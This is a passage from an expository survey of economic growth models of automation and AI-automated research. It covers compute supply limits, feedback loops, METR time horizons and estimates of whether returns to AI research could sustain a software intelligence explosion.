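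The 87 percent figure is a lower bound under their assumptions, but it depends heavily on those assumptions. The loss falls to 57 percent with σ at 0.1 and rises to 134 percent with σ at 0.5. A loss above 100 percent means that productivity would have declined without further automation. Freezing automation in 1987 would have eliminated 57 percent of later productivity growth in carmaking but only 20 percent in computer manufacturing, because so much of the improvement in computer manufacturing came through the baseline.

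The weakest input is the pace of automation. No official statistics count automated tasks, so Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT list the tasks in each sector and judge decade by decade which ones machines did. It put the automated share of private business at about a third in 1950. If automation had proceeded half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the guaranteed gap between machines and people would shrink from 3.6 points to 0.1, and a frozen set of tasks would no longer imply a large loss. Jones and Tonetti call the numbers preliminary. They also assume that machines would have improved just as quickly in the frozen economy, although firms might have directed their research elsewhere. The size of the loss depends more on the data than the mechanism does, because the mechanism follows from σ being below 1.

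Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with continued automation, with machines also doing part of the research. If automation proceeds as it has in private business, economic growth speeds up, but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as computer manufacturing did, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last human tasks. Charles Jones concludes that machines must take over the vast majority of the limiting tasks before growth accelerates, which delays the large gains.

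### Capital that the economy builds itself

In the frozen economy, machines improve but take over no new tasks. Aghion and colleagues study the opposite case, in which machines never improve but keep taking over tasks. Each year they take over a constant fraction of the tasks that people still do, so the human share of tasks shrinks steadily without reaching zero. The economy also invests a fixed share of its output in new capital.

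Each year the remaining workers concentrate on fewer tasks. Their multiplier, (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ)), grows at a constant rate equal to the fraction of remaining tasks automated each year divided by 1−σ. With σ at 0.5 and that fraction at 1 percent, the multiplier grows by 2 percent a year. Capital's multiplier meanwhile falls towards 1, its lower limit. In the long run the economy therefore behaves like an ordinary one in which workers become 2 percent more productive each year. Capital also grows at 2 percent, because investment is a fixed share of output.

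Capital accumulation makes steady growth possible with fixed labour. If the capital stock were also fixed, output couldn't exceed the sum of capital and labour, just as research capacity can't exceed L + X. In a simulation with 2 percent growth, machines end up doing nearly every task, yet capital receives only about a third of income. Workers receive the rest because the few tasks they still do are essential and scarce.

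The result holds only if automation is the sole form of technical progress and doesn't outpace investment by too much. Improvements in the machines themselves would generally upset the balance. If automation gets too far ahead of investment, capital becomes the scarce input, its share of income approaches 100 percent, and the rate of investment determines the rate of growth. Growth in research likewise depends on the supply of either researchers or compute, whichever is limiting it at the time.

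Aghion and colleagues apply the same reasoning to research. To keep this version simple, they have people alone produce goods, using the ideas that research supplies, while people and machines share the research. A one-time increase in the automated share of research raises the level of technology but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. Continuous automation raises the growth rate. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year, technology grows at

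g_A = (g_C + g_S) / β

where g_C is the growth rate of the researchers' multiplier and g_S is the growth rate of their number. With σ at 0.5, 1 percent of the remaining research tasks automated each year and β at 0.5, a constant number of researchers could sustain growth of 4 percent a year. Without automation, growth would fade to zero.

The formula assumes that capital grows faster than the researchers' multiplier, which is true here if β is below 1. In the example, capital grows at 4 percent and the multiplier at 2 percent, so machines are never scarce.

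Full automation of research changes the result from steady growth to an explosion. Machines then do all of the research, and the idea production function (with λ at 1 and the constant δ left out) becomes

dA/dt = K A^(1−β)

where K is the capital stock. Research adds to technology, better technology raises output, and part of the output becomes new machines that do more research. Aghion and colleagues prove that technology becomes infinite in finite time if β is below 1.

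With suitable units and no depreciation, technology A grows at the rate K/A^β and capital K at the rate A/K. The product of these rates is A^(1−β). Technology eventually grows faster than capital, so its growth rate must then exceed the square root of that product, A^((1−β)/2). When β is below 1, this lower limit rises as a power of A, so technology reaches infinity in finite time.

Whether β is below 1 depends on the technology. Jones estimates it at about 0.2 for chip density, well below 1, but at about 3 for the US economy. With β at 3, growth would fade even if machines did all the research, because people would still produce the goods, which would limit how many machines the economy could build.

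That limit disappears if machines produce all of the goods as well. Output is then A × K, and if a share s of it is invested, capital grows at the rate sA. Dividing the equation for capital by the one for technology gives dK/dA = sA^β, so K rises in proportion to A^(1+β). Substituting this into the idea production function makes dA/dt proportional to A², so technology becomes infinite in finite time whatever the value of β. Ideas becoming harder to find delays this but doesn't prevent it, because the stock of machines grows fast enough to compensate.

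The same distinction applies to chips in a laboratory. The earlier derivation of steady growth assumes that g_Z is constant and set outside the loop. If better technology also led to more chips, so that Z rose in proportion to A^ζ, then ζ (zeta) would add to the efficiency exponent, and the efficiency condition for acceleration would become λ(η + ζ) > β. A laboratory with λ and β at 1 and η at 0.8 fails the original condition, but it would meet the new one if each 1 percent improvement in technology brought it 0.3 percent more chips. The resulting acceleration would depend on factories as well as software, so it would not be a software intelligence explosion, and the factories would limit its speed.

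### Long-run growth when compute does the essential work

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less dramatic conclusion about full automation. In the paper's model, AI eventually learns to do every kind of work, but the compute needed for each kind falls only to a fixed minimum above zero. The total supply of compute grows without limit for reasons outside the model.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work might include producing energy and advancing science, and output can't keep growing unless this work expands too or becomes infinitely valuable. Supplementary work, perhaps hospitality or literature, can stay at its present level without limiting economic growth.

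All bottleneck work is eventually automated, because AI can do any of it with a finite amount of compute. If only people did some essential task, the amount of it would stay fixed while compute expanded the other work. Moving some compute to that task would then raise output more than leaving it elsewhere. People may still do bottleneck work alongside AI, but their work is worth only as much as the compute it saves. Human labour and compute therefore add together, as L and X do in Tadepalli's formula once the automated share passes the threshold.

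From then on, output grows as fast as compute does, even if technology stands still. Restrepo next lets the economy devote a constant fraction of its compute to research and assumes that compute grows at a constant rate g_Q. All work, scientific and productive, now counts as a bottleneck. In the long run, the growth rates are

technology: g_Q / β

output: g_Q (1 + 1/β)

If compute grows by 20 percent a year and β is 1, technology grows by 20 percent and output by 40 percent. If β is 3, technology grows by about 7 percent and output by about 27 percent. Output grows faster than compute because better technology also makes each unit of compute more productive.

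In Restrepo's model, technology grows at the steady rate λg_Z/(β−λη), with λ at 1 and η at 0. The compute needed for each research task stops falling at a minimum, so efficiency gains in those tasks cannot continue forever. Better technology also doesn't speed up chip production. Without either kind of feedback, growth cannot explode, and Restrepo notes that an explosion would require the amount of compute to explode too. Aghion and colleagues get an explosion from full automation because their machines are made from output, which research increases. Automated researchers do the same thing with a given stock of machines in both models, but the models differ in what determines the size of that stock.

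Growth in compute also affects when automation happens. In Tadepalli's model, the automated share of tasks depends only on technology, so AI takes over each task as soon as it can do it. Restrepo also considers a transition in which AI could do the work but compute is too scarce for automation to be worthwhile. Among the tasks that people with a given skill can do, AI first takes over those that need the least compute, then takes over the rest as the stock of compute grows. A laboratory in this position would automate more of its research by getting more chips, even if its AI did not become more capable.

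Research and production compete for compute throughout, and Restrepo derives the best long-run split. Suppose β is 1, compute grows by 20 percent a year, people discount the future by 2 percent a year, and a 1 percent gain in consumption is worth the same to them at every level of income. Research should then get about 48 percent of compute, or about 23 percent if β is 3 instead. An economy that starts behind on research should give it a larger share at first, since early discoveries improve everything that comes after them.

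The assumption that AI can do all bottleneck work with a finite amount of compute is essential. Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, examines what happens without it, using physical work such as handling objects as the example. Restrepo's model already allows some tasks to need far more compute than others, and a high requirement only delays automation. In an illustrative calculation by Bara, physical work needs ten million times as much compute as cognitive work. With compute growing at about 22 percent a year, AI takes over the cognitive work after about 12 years and the physical work after about 92.

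If no amount of compute can do some essential physical task, people do it permanently. Bara combines physical and cognitive work as a product, with σ equal to 1. With equal weights on the two kinds of work, a fixed workforce and no technological progress, output grows at half the rate of compute. When σ is below 1, output approaches a ceiling set by the people doing the physical task, and further growth in compute adds almost nothing.

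## What limits the growth of compute

Restrepo's model and the formula for steady growth both take the growth of compute as given. In practice it depends on how much companies spend on chips, how much computing power a dollar buys and how quickly old chips drop out of use. *GATE* puts these together in one equation for the total stock of AI compute, Q:

dQ/dt = I × H − δQ

Here I is yearly spending on computing hardware, H is the computing power that a dollar buys, and δ is the fraction of the stock that drops out of use each year. Q covers every use of AI chips, and Z is the part of Q that runs AI researchers. If companies keep dividing their chips among uses in the same proportions, Z grows as fast as Q.

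### Spending, better chips and replacement

*GATE* sets the depreciation rate δ at around 30 percent a year, far above the rate for most machinery, because chips fail and newer ones make them obsolete within a few years. If an industry has 100 units of compute and loses 30 in a year, it has to buy 30 to keep its stock constant. To grow by 10 percent it has to buy 40, three quarters of them replacements. To double it has to buy 130, of which less than a quarter are replacements.

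Replacement therefore takes up a small share of purchases during rapid growth and a large share afterwards. If the industry doubled its stock by buying 130 units and then bought another 130 every year, its growth would fall from 100 percent to 35 percent, then to 18 and 11 percent. The stock would level off at about 433 units even though purchases never fell, because at that size 130 units drop out each year.

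The compute stock Q grows steadily only if purchases keep rising. In the long run, its growth rate is the growth rate of spending plus the growth rate of computing power per dollar. A higher depreciation rate δ leaves a smaller stock for the same spending but doesn't change the stock's long-run growth rate.

Better chips also take longer to have an effect than better software, because the improvement reaches only newly bought chips. Suppose the industry with 100 units is about to lose 30 and buy 40, which would leave it with 110. If the new chips do twice as much per dollar, it will have the equivalent of 150. If software efficiency, ν, doubles instead, all 110 units will do the work of 220.

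### How long spending can outgrow the economy

Trammell and Korinek report a doubling time of about ten months for Nvidia's processors, which corresponds to growth of about 130 percent a year. If computing power per dollar improved by 40 percent a year, spending would have to grow by about 64 percent a year to sustain that rate.

According to Epoch AI's March 2025 announcement of *GATE*, 10 percent of world output was roughly 50 times global investment in compute at the time, so that investment was about 0.2 percent of output. If spending on compute grows by 64 percent a year while the world economy continues to grow by about 3 percent, compute's share of output would reach 10 percent in a little over eight years and pass 100 percent after 13 years.

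Spending on compute can grow faster than the economy while it is a small share of it, because companies can use profits from other businesses, borrow or sell shares. Investors will probably stop funding this growth well before the size of the economy makes it impossible, because chips lose their value so quickly that they have to earn back their cost within a few years. If a company buys chips for $100 billion and loses 30 percent of them each year, and each surviving chip earns a constant amount, the chips have to bring in $30 billion in the first year to eventually recover the purchase price, without paying for interest, electricity or staff.

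Once compute spending stops rising as a share of the economy, it grows by 3 percent a year. The stock of compute then grows by about 44 percent a year, nearly all of it from better chips, and its doubling time lengthens from ten months to about 23.

The ceiling would rise if AI made the economy grow faster. In *GATE*'s simulations, growth during automation is 2 to 20 times its recent average, or roughly 6 to 60 percent a year. At the top of that range, spending on compute could keep growing almost as fast as in the example without taking a larger share of output, but at the bottom it would have to grow far more slowly.

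### What fast expansion costs

*GATE* makes spending on compute an outcome of the model. An imaginary planner chooses how much of the world's output to invest in chips, in hardware and software research, and in ordinary capital. The planner then divides the compute between training AI systems and running them. Training widens the range of tasks AI can do, and running more copies gets more of those tasks done. Both raise output, which pays for more investment.

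Compute for running a system can partly replace compute for training it, since a system can solve harder problems when it works on them for longer. *GATE* assumes that using 10 to 100 times as much running compute can make up for a training run a tenth of the size. This substitution works only over a few factors of ten, after which a harder task requires a bigger training run.

The planner cannot buy chips at a constant price, because rapid expansion runs into shortages along the supply chain. Let x be the compute bought in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. *GATE*'s formula for adjustment costs then implies that each unit costs this multiple of its normal price:

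[ (1 + ax)^χ − 1 ] / (χax)

The constant a sets how soon the extra costs begin, and χ (chi) sets how steeply they rise. *GATE* considers values of χ above 2. The multiples below use the illustrative values a = 1 and χ = 3.

| Compute bought in a year, relative to the stock | Cost per unit, relative to the normal price |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.10 |
| 30% | 1.33 |
| 100% | 2.33 |
| 300% | 7 |

The cost of adding compute depends on the size of the existing stock, so expanding more slowly saves a lot of money. Ignoring depreciation, an industry that quadruples its stock in one year buys three times its original stock at seven times the normal price, so it spends 21 times what the original stock would cost at the normal price. If it instead doubles the stock in each of two years, it spends 7 times that amount.

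In the formula, a buyer can always get more chips by paying more. Real supply is less flexible, since a new chip factory takes about 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production, and supplies of specialised equipment and materials are also hard to increase quickly. During that time, a higher price mostly affects who gets the chips. Epoch AI acknowledges that electricity supply, chip-making capacity and other infrastructure could limit compute in ways not captured by the cost formula, and leaves them to later versions.

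Electricity could also limit the growth of compute. If the stock of compute grows by 130 percent a year and chips do 40 percent more computation per unit of electricity each year, the chips' demand for electricity grows by 64 percent a year and doubles about every 17 months. National electricity supplies grow much more slowly. As with spending, the chips' demand can keep growing faster than the total supply only while it is a small share of that total.

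The only physical limit in *GATE* caps usable compute at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, the amount that the most efficient conventional chips could perform using 1 percent of the solar energy the Earth receives. This is several hundred million times the world's capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI imply was equivalent to between 11 and 17 million Nvidia H100 chips. Even so, at today's growth rate, with the stock doubling every ten months, compute would reach the cap in about 24 years, so growth has to slow within a few decades regardless of spending.

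*GATE*'s simulations suggest that the world would invest heavily in AI long before the investment paid off. Spending on compute may exceed 10 percent of world output, and within two decades the world accumulates enough effective compute to automate most tasks. The model's planner invests this early because, in the basic version, it knows in advance what AI will be worth, whereas real companies have to persuade lenders and shareholders who do not know. In an optional version with uncertain returns, some of the investment happens later.

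Epoch AI advises against reading the results of its *GATE* model as precise predictions. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20 percent of world output to AI, nearly $20 trillion a year, which Epoch AI calls unrealistic. The model assumes that software alone can replace people at every task, though physical work would also need robots. It leaves out competing firms, market prices and the possibility that companies run short of training data. But it also leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, which would make the economy grow faster. The model is more useful for showing how investment, chips and automation affect one another than for predicting dates.

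### Training runs and the total stock

The largest training runs have grown faster than the stock of chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites a 2024 Epoch AI estimate that the compute used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. The total computing capacity of Nvidia chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year.

The compute used in training runs can grow faster than the stock of chips if runs use a larger share of the stock or last longer, but neither can continue for long. At those rates, if a run used 1 percent of the world's chips, a run of the same length about seven years later would need all of them. Slower growth in training compute would therefore not show that the stock was growing more slowly.

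Very large training runs also face another limit, because thousands of chips working on one model have to keep exchanging data. *GATE* cites work by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who calculate that the time this takes could severely limit runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. On Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would be enough to reach the lower end of that range in about ten weeks at full speed.

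A limit of this kind would restrict how capable AI systems could become through larger training runs. It would have much less effect on the number of automated researchers, because copies of a system can work on separate problems without exchanging data at every step.

### When research and output produce more compute

Compute growth can also come from the research that compute makes possible. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which research and automation in one field make research in the others more productive. The model has two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances spread between fields, for instance when better software speeds up research on chips. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and the extra output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive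 if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

A much simpler case than their general network shows how the loops combine. Suppose that AI does all of the research on software and chips, and that there is no shortage of anything else. Research capacity is then proportional to software efficiency times the stock of compute, and in the long run the stock grows as fast as spending times computing power per dollar. Each of these three factors can respond to research:

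- r_E, the efficiency returns, measures the response of software efficiency.
- r_H is how many times computing power per dollar doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.
- r_Y is how many times spending on compute doubles, because research has made the economy richer.

By the same reasoning as for software alone, growth accelerates if the three numbers add up to more than 1:

r_E + r_H + r_Y > 1

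If r_E is 0.6, software cannot sustain acceleration alone. Adding an r_H of 0.3 for hardware raises the total to 0.9, which is still too little. Adding an r_Y of 0.2 for the economic loop, the weakest of the three, raises it to 1.1, which is enough. This calculation extends the earlier result for a laboratory whose technology brings it more chips. It separates the chips that come from better hardware from those that come from higher spending.

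The history of chips suggests that r_H could be large. Jones estimates an idea difficulty, β, of about 0.2 for chip density, which implies that density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort. If AI could do all the research, and if computing power per dollar responded to it as density did, better hardware would be enough for acceleration even with constant spending.

Chip density is different from computing power per dollar, and the past rate of improvement cannot continue all the way to the physical limits. In *GATE*, hardware improves more slowly as it approaches a maximum. If that maximum were 1,000 times today's level, the slowdown would halve the growth from hardware research once hardware had improved about 32-fold, which is halfway to the maximum on a logarithmic scale. Hardware research also needs experiments in factories, which AI researchers cannot replace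 by thinking faster.

Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and only 5 percent automation in other sectors, simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. This 5 percent is enough because the feedback loops in other sectors can be weak, as long as they add enough to the software loop for the total to overcome diminishing returns.

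At the construction times that *GATE* cites, the cycle of new chips helping to build the next factory could repeat only about three times in six years. The simulation is therefore better evidence that modest automation outside software can change the outcome than evidence for a particular date. Davidson and colleagues also find that their result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough, which resembles Tadepalli's condition on capability returns.

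The strength of the combined loops is still hard to establish from data. Cunningham and colleagues include economic feedback in one version of their model, but they leave it to future work to estimate its condition for acceleration and to add a separate hardware sector.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough probabilities that each of three loops could sustain accelerating progress by itself: about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production. It puts the probability higher still if all three work together. These probabilities are judgements based on a qualitative argument, though the argument draws on mathematical work by Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, who also co-authored the network model.

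On these figures, the loops most likely to sustain acceleration also take the longest to complete. A better chip design has no effect until the chips are manufactured, and extra production may need new factories. Even if acceleration is likely in the long run, it could be delayed for years while factories are built.

### Machines that build machines

Chip production differs from the two research loops because it can grow without any new ideas. Trammell and Korinek distinguish full automation of production from automation of research for this reason. They conclude that automating production alone would have a dramatic effect on growth because machines could then replicate themselves, and they consider this result robust.

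Suppose that machines do all the work in an economy and each year produce output worth half their value. If the economy reinvests 40 percent of its output, its stock of machines expands by 20 percent a year before wear. If 10 percent of the machines wear out each year, the stock grows by 10 percent a year indefinitely, even if technology doesn't change. Today's economy cannot do this because it would soon have too few people to work with the extra machines.

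This kind of growth is sensitive to depreciation. If all machines depreciated as quickly as chips, at 30 percent a year, the same economy would have to reinvest 60 percent of its output just to keep its capital stock constant. But chips would be only part of that stock, and factories, power stations and other buildings last much longer.

If AI automated research but not production, people would still have to do the construction. AI might design a far better chip or a cheaper factory, but the number of electricians, builders and technicians would limit how quickly anyone could build it. A company whose AI did all of its research could still depend on an ordinary supply chain for its compute.

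### How much a slowdown would delay AI

If compute growth slows and no feedback loop replaces it, AI progress slows too. Whitfill and colleagues estimate by how much, using METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for the longest tasks an AI agent completes with a given reliability. At 50 percent reliability, the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. OpenAI's compute for research and training also grew at a roughly constant rate over a similar period.

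In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of algorithms. Algorithms improve through the idea production function, with compute for experiments as the only input. Slower compute growth therefore hurts twice, once through smaller training runs and again through fewer experiments. If training and experiments keep the same shares of compute, then in the long run

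growth of time horizon = γ (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here γ (gamma) is the percentage by which the time horizon rises with 1 percent more training compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. With these values, slightly more than half of the effect comes directly from training compute and the rest from algorithms. Halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, whatever the exact values.

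The forecast uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, as reported by The Information in September 2025. It assumes that computing power per dollar keeps improving as it did from 2018 to 2025, and that after 2030 compute continues to grow at its projected rate for 2029–2030. Under these assumptions, compute grows about as fast as before until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

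An AI that can do a month-long task with 50 percent reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, the year projected from the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the same milestone is delayed by seven years. For week-long tasks at 50 percent reliability, the delay is only two years.

Later milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown. If growth fell to a third of its old rate in 2028, for example, a milestone due in 2029 would arrive in 2031, and one due in 2031 would arrive in 2037.

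Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of the model on two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, across about four orders of magnitude of compute, as the model predicts. But two families are little evidence, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The gains also levelled off slightly at the largest sizes. If that pattern is real, delays would be longer, and the delay for week-long tasks would grow from two years to seven.

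Adding human researchers to the model makes less difference. If OpenAI's staff kept growing by 60 percent a year, halving compute growth would slow the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent.

The most important assumption is that research labour, human or automated, does not limit algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues point out that this assumption rules out a software intelligence explosion. Their forecast applies if experiments are the bottleneck, or until automated research becomes strong enough to break the link between compute and progress. If time horizons grew faster while compute grew no faster than before, that would be a testable sign of such a break.

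The scenario also concerns the plans of one company, OpenAI, whose compute could grow more slowly than the world's if competitors bought a larger share of the chips, or faster if OpenAI outbid them. Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario primarily illustrative, and their method can project the time horizon for any other path of compute.

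## What the measurements say about efficiency and automation

Nobody can observe the exponents in the two conditions for a software intelligence explosion, because technology, A, has no natural unit. Tadepalli shows that growth rates can take their place. If technology and research capacity have both been growing at steady rates, the idea production function requires βg_A = λg_R. Efficiency grows at the rate g_ν = ηg_A. Dividing the second equation by the first removes technology and leaves a ratio that data can fill in:

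r_E = λη/β = g_ν / g_R

The share of tasks left to people shrinks at the rate g_α = μg_A, and the same step gives

r_C = g_α / ((1−σ) g_R)

These growth rates are logarithmic, so 0.69 a year means a doubling every year and 1.10 means a tripling.

AI did only a small part of the research in the years the data cover, so Tadepalli measures g_R by the growth of laboratory staff. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, its staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, and a broader estimate for AI laboratories is 2.4-fold. Together, these estimates put g_R at 0.86. Efficiency therefore has to improve about 2.4-fold a year for r_E to exceed 1. If the laboratories had hired more slowly and made the same progress, the required rate would be lower.

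### The automated share from task lengths

Measuring g_α is harder, because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks or a record of which ones AI can do. Anthropic has come closest. Its researchers Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright sorted the company's model research into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI has automated it. They published only the totals, so Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead.

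The method measures each research task by the hours an expert needs for it, and weights tasks by those hours. It assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. The automated share is then the fraction of all research hours that people spend on tasks shorter than the horizon. The last assumption is that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, which means that each doubling of length reduces the hours in still longer tasks by the same proportion:

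1 − α = constant × h^(−k)

Here h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly the hours of work decrease as tasks get longer. Tadepalli estimates k at 1.31, so each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that people still do.

METR found that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, a growth rate of 1.93 a year. Part of that growth came from larger training runs, which would stop growing if compute were fixed. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of the horizon's growth to software. Multiplying 1.31, 0.46 and 1.93 gives a g_α of about 1.16 a year. At that rate, if people still did half of the research, software improvements alone would reduce their share to about 16 percent after a year.

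Tadepalli estimates k from only 15 tasks. METR timed people on 96 of the tasks in the sample, and these 15 were the ones that took longer than four hours. None took longer than 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four gives a k of 0.52. Estimates from two other sets of tasks are higher, at 1.87 for programmers working on their own open-source projects and 1.34 for professional tasks in 44 occupations. None of the three sets is a sample of AI research. METR's tasks also have automatic scoring and a clearly defined goal, which real research often lacks, so the horizon may overstate how much research AI can do.

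### How often both conditions hold

The calculation needs six inputs.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency growth, g_ν | 0.92 a year | 0.42–2.02 |
| Growth of research staff, g_R | 0.86 a year | 0.64–1.15 |
| Growth of the time horizon | 1.93 a year | 1.57–2.36 |
| Software's share of that growth | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 |
| Tail of task lengths, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 |
| Elasticity of substitution, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 |

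At the baseline values, r_E is 1.07 and r_C is 3.45. Each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of two that the next doubling requires. Each doubling of research also raises the human-bottleneck bound about 11-fold.

To see how much the uncertainty matters, Tadepalli draws the six inputs at random 200,000 times. In 95 percent of the draws, r_E lies between 0.45 and 2.52 and r_C between 0.60 and 8.22. The median r_C is 2.01, below the baseline of 3.45, because the ranges for k and σ extend further below their baselines than above them.

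| Returns above 1 | Share of draws | What stops acceleration when chips and staff are fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both | 49% | Nothing in the model |
| Only r_C | 37% | Too little growth in automated labour |
| Only r_E | 7% | Tasks that only people can do |
| Neither | 7% | Both |

The fixed stock of compute stops the acceleration in the 37 percent of draws where only r_C exceeds 1. In those draws, a steadily growing stock would sustain steady growth.

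The 49 percent is the share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to span the published evidence, and Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. The evidence comes from past AI development, when compute and staff were both growing. Whether r_E exceeds 1 also depends on small differences. If experiment compute counts as a research input alongside staff, g_R rises to about 1.15 and r_E falls to 0.80.

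The finding that efficiency is the tighter constraint is more robust, because r_E is lower than r_C in 80 percent of draws. It could still reverse if several inputs changed together. Using the k of 0.52 lowers the baseline r_C to about 1.4, and using the σ of 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the US economy lowers it to about 1.9. Together, the two changes lower it to about 0.8, which is below the baseline r_E.

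Efficiency growth matters most to the result. Learning its true value would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24 percent for the other five inputs together. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth meets both conditions, while 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth do.

### Four measures of efficiency growth

Tadepalli's baseline of 0.92 is a weighted average of four published rates. The only one that concerns the cost of running AI gets half of the weight, because that is the kind of efficiency in the model.

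*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell. It takes archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 for tokens, the fragments of text by which providers charge, and multiplies them by the number of tokens each model used on the benchmark. For the models that offered the best scores for their price, the cost fell five- to tenfold a year.

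Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and stronger competition. To remove the effect of competition, the team looked at open-weight models, which any provider can run and which should therefore sell at close to cost. After they divided by the fall in hardware prices, a gain of about threefold per year remained. Tadepalli uses their figure of 3.22 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Its 90 percent interval is 1.54 to 6.75, and r_E would be below 1 at the lower end and above 2 at the upper end.

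The other three rates concern the computation needed to train a model, and each gets a sixth of the weight. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) compared language models released between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu found that it halved every nine months for image recognition. The last rate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) and covers only improvements that help equally at every scale of training.

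| What the rate measures | Efficiency gain per year | g_ν | r_E on this rate alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of running open-weight models | 3.2-fold | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image classifiers | 2.5-fold | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training gains that do not depend on scale | 1.09-fold | 0.09 | 0.10 |

r_E is a little above 1 with three of the four rates and near 0.1 with the other. If Tadepalli had left out that low rate and kept the other weights in proportion, the baseline r_E would have been about 1.26.

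### Efficiency gains that needed more compute

The low rate comes from experiments in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with and without individual modern improvements, such as newer ways to normalise the numbers inside the network. Most saved less than half of the compute. Together, the changes made since the LSTM, an older design, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7.

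The team trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes to test whether efficiency gains grow with model size. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to 2023 training runs gives a gain of about 350 times. A better balance between model size and training data adds a further factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale. By contrast, a modern transformer and one without the improvements made since 2017 gained almost equally from extra compute.

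Tadepalli cites a total gain of 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023, of which scale-dependent changes account for 2,700-fold. A later version of the paper revises these figures to 3,360-fold and 1,309-fold. In both versions, scale-independent improvements contribute only about 2.6-fold over the eleven years, or about 9% a year.

Past efficiency gains may therefore have needed growing compute. A company that switched to transformers gained little efficiency while its training runs were small and more each time it enlarged them, even if its researchers discovered nothing new. A historical average would include this growth in efficiency as algorithmic progress, but the growth would stop once training compute stopped growing.

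An r_E of 0.1 is probably too low, at least for a laboratory that already has many chips. The gain from a transformer depends on the size of the training run, so a laboratory with large but fixed training runs would still get the full gain for that size from adopting it. A better comparison measures how much algorithms improved at a fixed scale. At 10^16 operations, a very small training run, Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain at perhaps 20-fold. Spread over eleven years, that is 0.27 a year, which would make r_E about 0.3. At the scale of 2023, the full 3,360-fold gain comes to 0.74 a year and an r_E of about 0.86.

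Even the higher figure leaves r_E below 1, but it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the trend for LSTMs would considerably change the result for large models. The total also leaves out better training data and other improvements that the team could not test. On the other hand, if researchers needed larger and larger tests to recognise the transformer's value, a laboratory with fixed compute would have gained less than these figures suggest.

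The measured growth in efficiency also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers, in which only part of the network processes each token. The efficiency of the series grows by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at twice that of ordinary transformers. A laboratory that wants to improve today's models therefore cannot count on repeating a growth rate measured against models from 2012.

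The rate at which running costs fall may also depend on growing compute, although it concerns a different kind of efficiency. Developers can spend more on training to make a model cheaper to run, for instance by training a small model for much longer or training it to imitate a large one. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much training compute can cut the compute needed to run a model about tenfold. Training compute has recently grown about 4.5-fold a year. If developers had used all of that growth to make models cheaper to run, running costs would have fallen between 2.1- and 4.5-fold a year from this source alone.

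They used much of it to make models more capable instead, so the true contribution is smaller. But the threefold annual gain in *The Price of Progress* includes savings of this kind, and nobody has measured how much of that gain would remain if training runs stopped growing.

### Faster and slower estimates

Other recent estimates are much higher. Cunningham and colleagues list two that cover the whole process of building a model, including training after the initial training on text. One is 3.5-fold a year, and the other, which Anson Ho of Epoch AI published in February 2026, is tenfold. Dividing by Tadepalli's g_R would give an r_E of about 1.5 for the first and 2.7 for the second.

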